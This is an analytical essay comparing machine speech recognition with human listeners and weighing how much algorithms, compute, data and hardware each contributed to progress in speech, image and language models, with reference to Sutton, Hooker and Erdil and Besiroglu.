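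*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared 29 people with recognisers from Google and OpenAI on New Jersey licence plate numbers played over simulated faulty radio links. The people generally did better than every recogniser. One letter of a licence plate is almost no help in predicting the next, so being good at predicting text gives a recogniser little advantage.

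### Words that nobody said

People tend to leave a gap when they can't make out a word, while recognisers often fill it. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* compared listeners with Whisper on Arabic speech in noise. Listeners with normal sight and hearing left out 19% of words and added 6%, while Whisper left out 7% and added 19%. In the British test, people wrote fragments of sentences, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, and Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences with the wrong content. Errors like Whisper's are the most dangerous for a reader because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

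Speech recognisers transcribed noise as speech even before they used neural networks. Lippmann wrote in 1997 that many good recognisers could turn ordinary background sounds into well-formed sentences, whereas even children can tell speech from other noise. An HMM system had to find the best word sequence for whatever sound it received. Attention models have a further weakness because they don't have to move steadily through the recording. During silence or noise, the decoder can produce plausible text that nobody spoke, or keep repeating the same phrase.

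Such failures can greatly raise an average error rate. In the tests by de Oliveira and colleagues, repeated text pushed Whisper's error rate on one recording above 2,000%. They capped each recording's error at 100% when computing the averages in the table, which lowers Whisper's average. The Whisper models added the most words in heavy noise, and the team found Parakeet's transcripts the most reliable. This is probably partly because Parakeet is a transducer, a design that moves through the recording in order.

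Many systems run a speech detector first so that the recogniser never receives silence, but the detector can also discard real speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on whispered speech. One Whisper set-up, whose detector was discarding audio, got 1.0% of words wrong in normal speech and 42.9% in whispers, where nearly all the errors were omissions. Another version of Whisper got only 2.1% of whispered words wrong. Four other systems, including ones from Qwen and Zoom, left out 26% to 32% of whispered words. The paper traced Qwen's omissions to the researchers' own set-up rather than the model. Gemini and ElevenLabs avoided the problem, losing less than one percentage point of accuracy on whispers.

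### Hours of listening

Machines that match people at speech recognition have generally needed far more speech to learn from. According to the University of Zurich's summary, Whisper Large v3 was trained on more than 500 years of nonstop speech, whereas people reach the same performance in a handful of years. Moore roughly estimates that a ten-year-old has heard 10,000 hours of speech. Whisper Large v3 was trained on 5 million hours, 500 times as much.

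That ratio overstates how much data the machine needed, because the original Whisper's accuracy in English barely improved over the last 12.5-fold increase in its training data. Before that increase, the data would have included about 35,000 hours of English, which is within the range Moore estimated for an adult. The extra hours may have helped more in heavy noise.

The self-supervised model wav2vec 2.0 offers a closer comparison. One version was pretrained only on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audio, about as much speech as Moore thought a two-year-old had heard. With transcripts for 100 of those hours and help from a language model, it got only 5.0% of words wrong on the harder audiobooks. A two-year-old could not transcribe a novel, but can cope with speech in kitchens, with the television on or with several people talking. In Patman and Chodroff's noisiest conditions, by contrast, a wav2vec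 2.0 model trained on 960 hours often wrote gibberish.

Most of the differences between a child and a recogniser don't show up in a count of hours. A child sees what people are talking about and can ask questions and get answers, while a recogniser gets transcripts that spell out every word. A child also learns to speak and to understand, which a recogniser's score doesn't measure, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution instead of random weights. The recogniser is trained on thousands of voices, while the child hears mostly a few. Another difference is how quickly people learn new words. They can often pick up a new name after hearing it once or twice, and Lippmann cites an estimate that a high school graduate knows more than 160,000 words, which means learning about ten a day.

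## What the speech case implies for other kinds of machine perception

Writers on artificial intelligence often cite speech recognition as evidence about what drives progress in general. In 2013, it seemed to show that gains in machine perception soon level off. In 2019, a well-known essay used it to argue that computing power matters more than human knowledge.

### A plateau that did not last

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) surveyed logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Where Grace could compare the two, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of their combined contribution. Later work fits this range. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a test of chess programs at a fixed processor speed, which found hardware to be about twice as important as software.

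Grace made no such split for machine learning. She reported steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, and her evidence on speech was NIST's chart of error rates and Moore's straight-line forecast. She also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2012 that software for most vision and language tasks tended to level off "considerably below human abilities". In an email that Grace reproduces, Davis described how this usually happens. An almost trivial method gets perhaps 75% of cases right, a moderate amount of work brings a clear improvement, and a great deal of data and tuning brings a little more. After that, researchers can only add more data and tuning, for smaller and smaller gains. Moore shared this view of speech, and in 2012 he thought error on conversations was approaching a floor between 20% and 50%.

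Microsoft's 2011 network had already gone below that range on telephone calls, and by 2016 the error rate on Switchboard was 5.8%. In October 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, while the other entrants had about 25%. Davis called this result startling but treated it as an exception. He and Moore described the last years of one family of methods fairly well but, like Fortner in 2010, expected too little from the next. Their pessimism stayed accurate for longer on some tasks, such as transcribing conversation at dinner parties, where the best systems of 2024 still had error rates above 30%.

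Part of the apparent slowdown came from measuring progress in percentage points. Grace warned that progress can slow on one measure while it speeds up on another. Error on Switchboard fell by 24 points between 1995 and 2000, from 43% to 19.3%, and by 10 points between 2011 and 2016, from 16.1% to 5.8%. In relative terms, the later reduction was larger, at 64% compared with 55%.

### Sutton's four observations

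Richard Sutton, who works on machines that learn by trial and error, drew a different conclusion from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computing keeps getting cheaper. A research project lasts a few years, so researchers plan for the computers they have and add their own knowledge to get a quick improvement. Soon afterwards much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake theirs.

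He bases this on four observations about the past, and the history of speech recognition supports some of them better than others. The first is that researchers often try to build their knowledge into their systems. Speech researchers plainly did this, from the grammars of the 1970s to the pronouncing dictionaries of the 2010s.

The second claim, that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, was usually true in speech recognition. In the Sphinx tests, for example, separate models for short, carelessly spoken words removed a quarter of the errors when the system used its grammar.

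Sutton's third observation is that knowledge built in by researchers eventually stops helping and even holds back further progress. The record in speech recognition is mixed. Deep networks made some hand-built adjustments less useful, such as the correction for the length of a speaker's vocal tract. But in 2019 a hybrid with a pronouncing dictionary still made fewer errors than an attention model trained on the same audiobooks, and most recognisers still start from spectra spaced to match human hearing. Bourlard's complaint in the 1990s suggests that a general method that learns from data can also hold a field back. Laboratories had tuned one such method, the HMM, so thoroughly that any new design looked worse at first.

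The fourth observation is that breakthroughs come from scaling up computation through search and learning. The deep networks of 2011 fit this well, but Sutton's earlier example, the DARPA competition of the 1970s, does not. Harpy won it with hand-written knowledge and less computing than its rivals, whereas Sutton says HMMs won it with much more computation. HMMs did win about ten years later, so he is right about the general trend.

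Even if all four observations are correct, they don't show that algorithms matter little. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and somebody had to invent beam search, backpropagation and CTC before more computing could help. In the dynamic time warping example, no affordable computer could have checked $10^{36}$ alignments one by one. Sutton argues for preferring algorithms that keep improving as computing grows, so it is a mistake to cite his argument as evidence that hardware, rather than algorithms, caused the improvement.

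Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" mentions the huge training sets behind recent speech systems but credits computation for the improvement. However, a network with ample computing power did much worse when trained on only 100 hours of transcribed speech than the same design did with 960 hours.

Another difficulty is that some built-in structure survived. Sutton himself writes that modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution reuses one small filter across the whole image, which assumes that an edge looks the same wherever it appears. For an image of 200 by 200 pixels, a layer that connects every pixel to every point in an output of the same size needs 1.6 billion weights, while a single 3 by 3 filter needs nine. A convolutional network therefore has far less to learn from its examples. The Conformer does something similar for sound.

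Sutton could fairly reply that convolution builds in very little knowledge compared with what researchers once built in. Later image networks based on the Transformer do without much of it. But the miniature vision transformer that Karpathy trained with the data and computing of 1989 did badly. The evidence from speech and images therefore suggests the narrower lesson that built-in structure can substitute for data and computing when these are scarce.

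### Ideas that suit the available chips

Sutton treats computing as a single quantity that grows over time. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the kind of computer matters too. An idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and used it to train convolutional networks in 1989, but the field didn't widely accept deep networks until about 2012. Hooker blames this largely on ordinary processors, which work through instructions one at a time and exchange data with memory through a narrow channel, so they are poorly suited to the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on. Several groups built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market nobody could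 pay for repeated redesigns. Even in 2020, a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. Video games eventually created a market for GPUs. Hooker compares a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with one a year later that did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Speech recognition fits her account. Unlike network training, GMM training divides easily among ordinary computers, so GMMs suited the machines laboratories had before GPUs. This helps explain why networks overtook GMMs around 2010 instead of 1995. It explains less of the size of their advantage, since most of the gain on Switchboard came from depth. GPUs made deep networks practical to train, but they don't explain why the extra layers helped.

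More worryingly, Hooker suggests that better ideas may be losing now because they don't suit current hardware. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on GPUs and similar chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about Transformers, because chip makers now design for them and may leave alternatives without efficient hardware. Neither example shows that a better idea is losing, and Hooker concedes it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other machines.

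In a comparison of speech models, Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers improved more quickly than LSTMs as computing grew. They counted arithmetic operations instead of hours of computer time, so a design gained nothing from running faster on a GPU. Chips therefore can't be the whole explanation for the difference.

### What image recognition gained from each input

AlexNet is the closest parallel to the 2011 result on Switchboard. Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks in the 1980s, wrote in an email that Grace reproduces that the method was his own old network with a few tricks. He credited an extremely efficient GPU program, which trained the network in about a week on one machine and let the team spend eight months trying variations. All entrants in the contest had the same set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, so extra images can explain little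 of AlexNet's lead. That lead was a relative reduction in error of about 40%, compared with a third on Switchboard.

LeCun called AlexNet a success of "big data" because the program could use so many images. Calling it a success of GPUs or of a 1980s algorithm would be just as accurate, and a single result can't show how much each of the three contributed.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms by holding accuracy constant. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Hernandez and Brown reimplemented 15 popular image networks and measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The requirement fell 44-fold in about seven years, halving every 16 months. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold over the same period. But AlexNet's accuracy became an easy target, and Erdil and Besiroglu think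 a harder one would have shown faster progress.

Their own study used published results from 124 image networks. They fitted a formula in which accuracy $P$, the share of images that a network labels correctly at its first attempt, is the product of two terms:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154 \ln c$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.063 \ln d$$

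Here $c$ is the training compute and $d$ the number of training images, both as multiples of AlexNet's. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of one input limits the benefit of the other. The formula doesn't measure algorithms directly. Their contribution is taken to be any year-to-year improvement that compute and images don't explain.

The formula gives an accuracy of 61% for AlexNet. A laboratory in 2016 that used ten times the compute and the same images would reach 75%. With 2016 methods and AlexNet's compute, accuracy would be 71%, and with 2012 methods and ten times the compute, it would be 66%. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes could be made, as in the Shapley decomposition, algorithms account for about 9.5 of the 14.4 points gained, or 66%, and compute accounts for the other 34%.

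Erdil and Besiroglu did this for pairs of real networks. ResNeXt-101 was a strong convolutional network trained on the same images as AlexNet. The later networks BiT-L and ViT-H/14 used many more images.

| Networks compared | Error removed (points) | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 24.0 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none added |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 24.2 | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
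| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 24.8 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 6.6 | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the improvement, depending on the pair compared. Their share was largest in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later. Overall, algorithms and compute contributed about equally.

The estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms made a given amount of compute twice as effective every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The yearly coefficient of 0.159 could plausibly be as low as 0.028. Using 0.028 in the 2016 example, with the other values unchanged, cuts the algorithms' share from 66% to about 30%. The coefficients are not independent, so changing only one exaggerates the uncertainty a little, but an estimate of 71% clearly doesn't rule out 50%.

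The speech experiments provide only parts of a decomposition like this. IBM tested two models on two amounts of speech, the NOTSOFAR-1 meetings allow a comparison of microphones and software, and Chen and colleagues varied model size, data and compute within one design. None of these studies fits a single formula to many systems over many years. Fitting such a formula would require each system's training hours and compute, which companies often don't disclose, and the formula would need to include recording hardware as a fourth input.

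Such a formula would also leave out people. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model research output as a product of computing $K$ and researchers $L$:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}\,L^{0.8}$$

In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, doubling computing alone raises output by only 15%. This roughly matches the numbers of papers and patents, which doubled about every ten years while computing doubled every two. Scores on machine-learning tests, including image classification, improved much faster than the formula predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this is because AI was taking a growing share of the world's computing. They took the formula's exponent for computing, 0.2, from the share of research firms' income that doesn't go to pay, not from an experiment on AI, so it is weak evidence of how much computing contributes. But the history of speech recognition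 also suggests that, as in their model, faster computers help partly by making researchers more productive.

### Gains that grow with scale

The image formula assumes that a year's progress in algorithms is worth the same multiple of compute to everyone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a new algorithm can either shift the line relating a model's ability to the logarithm of its training compute or make that line steeper. A shift saves small and large laboratories the same proportion of their compute, as the formula assumes, but a steeper line saves a larger proportion for laboratories that use more compute.

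*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for steeper scaling lines in language models. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Its main model left out changes of slope because they seemed negligible in the historical data.

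Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and changed one component at a time. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate reductions. They then varied the size of the models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these trends to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the level that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, they estimated a total reduction of 3,360-fold. The Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text accounted for 88% of that reduction, measured in logarithms.

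In that case, much of the seemingly steady progress from new algorithms is actually the growing benefit of two old ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, gives a hypothetical example in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, and nobody invents anything in between. The usual way of measuring progress would still report a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

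The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers, each with the same added feature that halves the compute it needs. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve compared with ordinary Transformers.

The 3,360 figure is the least certain part of this work. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out in a newsletter post that the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ operations. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends the lines by about five orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The small-scale results don't depend on this extrapolation, and they show that a saving measured at one size needn't apply at another.

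### Better data counted as better algorithms

A second problem with such estimates, according to the Epoch AI post, is that they usually count everything except compute, including better training data, as "algorithmic progress". The programmer and researcher Beren Millidge had objected to the term for this reason, and a forum post, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, takes up his argument. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data. They filter web text, pay experts to write examples and train small models on the output of large ones.

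Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of training recipe and training text in language models. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained every recipe on every collection. Moving from the oldest text to the newest reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 3.7 for moving from the oldest recipe to the newest.

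They report that the gains from recipes and from data were largely independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But their combined yearly rate amounts to a compute saving of about a factor of 15 over the six years. Independent savings would multiply to 44, so the two savings must overlap considerably.

The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han used small ones, which have little capacity to spare for poor text, and tested them on fairly easy questions. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small-scale comparison can't detect.

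### Do these findings carry over to perception?

Language models learn to predict text, and recognising a sound or an image is a different task. For the claim about scale, Droppo and Elibol provide a direct test in speech. In their experiments, loss above the floor fell with compute at a slope of 0.197 for Transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs. If the two designs are equally good at some amount of compute $C_0$, then beyond that point the LSTM needs more compute than the Transformer by a factor of

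$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Transformer}}} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{Transformer}}}{C_0}\right)^{0.197/0.167\,-\,1}$$

The exponent is 0.18, so the Transformer's advantage grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. At a thousand times $C_0$, it reaches a factor of 3.5. The savings that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for language models also grow with compute, but faster, slightly more than doubling with each tenfold increase. The speech result is for predicting upcoming sound, and none of these studies measured the advantage for word errors.

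Dependence on scale seems to be a property of particular inventions, the Transformer above all, so each new method needs its own test. Hestness and colleagues found that error fell with the same slope for a CTC network and an attention model as the amount of speech grew. IBM's network for broadcast news became less useful with more data. The small Conformer kept most of the improvement on audiobooks with only 10 million weights.

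If scale does matter for images, the shares for AlexNet and its successors need rechecking. The yearly term in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would then include growing gains from older inventions, and part of the 71% would be due jointly to algorithms and compute.

In image recognition, as in speech, better data can be mistaken for better algorithms. Measured by hours of training data, Lamel's system trained on filtered broadcasts looks 3.6 times more efficient than the one trained on unfiltered broadcasts, and anyone who measured only hours and error rates would attribute the difference to the algorithm. Erdil and Besiroglu count images in the same way, so cleaner or better-chosen photographs would also appear as algorithmic progress. The developers of NVIDIA's Canary credit its efficiency to both a better network and a better mix of data, but without a grid like Patel and Han's, no one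 can say how much each contributed.

### A task with little data

People who credit the improvement in speech recognition to different causes, such as better algorithms or more data, will have different expectations for a sense such as touch, which has no equivalent of the recorded speech on the web, and for languages that few people have recorded.

If speech recognition improved mainly because of more data, progress on perception tasks with few recordings has to wait until more are collected. As a rough guide, the scaling laws for speech, with slopes of 0.22 to 0.30, imply that a system trained on 100 hours would make five to eight times as many errors as the same system trained on 100,000. The first few hundred hours would reduce errors far more than the same amount added later, as they did for Samoan and Romansh.

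If speech recognition improved mainly because of computing power, the shortage of touch data should matter less, provided that computers can generate the missing experience. Sutton gives the example of Go, where programs learned by playing against themselves. The equivalent for touch would be a simulator of hands and objects, or robots that practise on their own. Speech recognition did not need such a method, so its history offers little evidence about whether one would work.

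If algorithms accounted for most of the improvement in speech recognition, researchers should look for methods that learn more from each example. The speech results are encouraging, since wav2vec 2.0 made about a quarter as many errors as an HMM hybrid trained on the same 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks, although it also used untranscribed audio. Built-in knowledge should also stay useful for longer in other perception tasks than Sutton expects, since the hybrid's pronunciation dictionary gave it its largest lead over early attention models when transcripts were scarcest.

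Recording hardware might matter more for touch than it did for speech. Telephones and microphones had been mass-produced for decades before anyone trained a large recogniser, and recordings from different devices are similar enough to combine. If touch sensors differ more from one another, a laboratory that changes its sensor may lose much of the value of its old data.

Speech recognition for rare languages is in a better position than machine touch because it can use data from other languages. Different languages share many sounds, and a network can learn these from languages with plenty of recordings. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a larger model made fewer errors in the languages with the least speech data, even without new recordings of them. It is unclear what other data could help with touch in this way.

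### Slower growth in computing

The attributions also lead to different predictions about what would happen if computing power grew more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, algorithms account for about 42% of the yearly growth on the compute side of Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. If compute then stopped growing, image recognition would keep improving at somewhat less than half its former speed.

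If gains depend on scale, the slowdown would be worse. Laboratories would keep what the Transformer had already given them, but its advantage would stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Past that point, even a sudden jump in their quality brings no improvement until more compute is available. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute would make new methods harder to find, because some of the best may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small experiments.

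Sutton's preference for general methods depends on computing becoming cheaper. He accepts that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A long slowdown in the fall of computing costs would therefore make expert knowledge more valuable again.

If progress comes mainly from better data, slower growth in computing power should hold it back less, at least while there is still better data to collect.

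None of this would make much difference for clear English speech, because Parakeet already does better than Whisper, a larger recogniser. Speakers of languages with little recorded speech would probably lose the most, since larger models still help with those languages.
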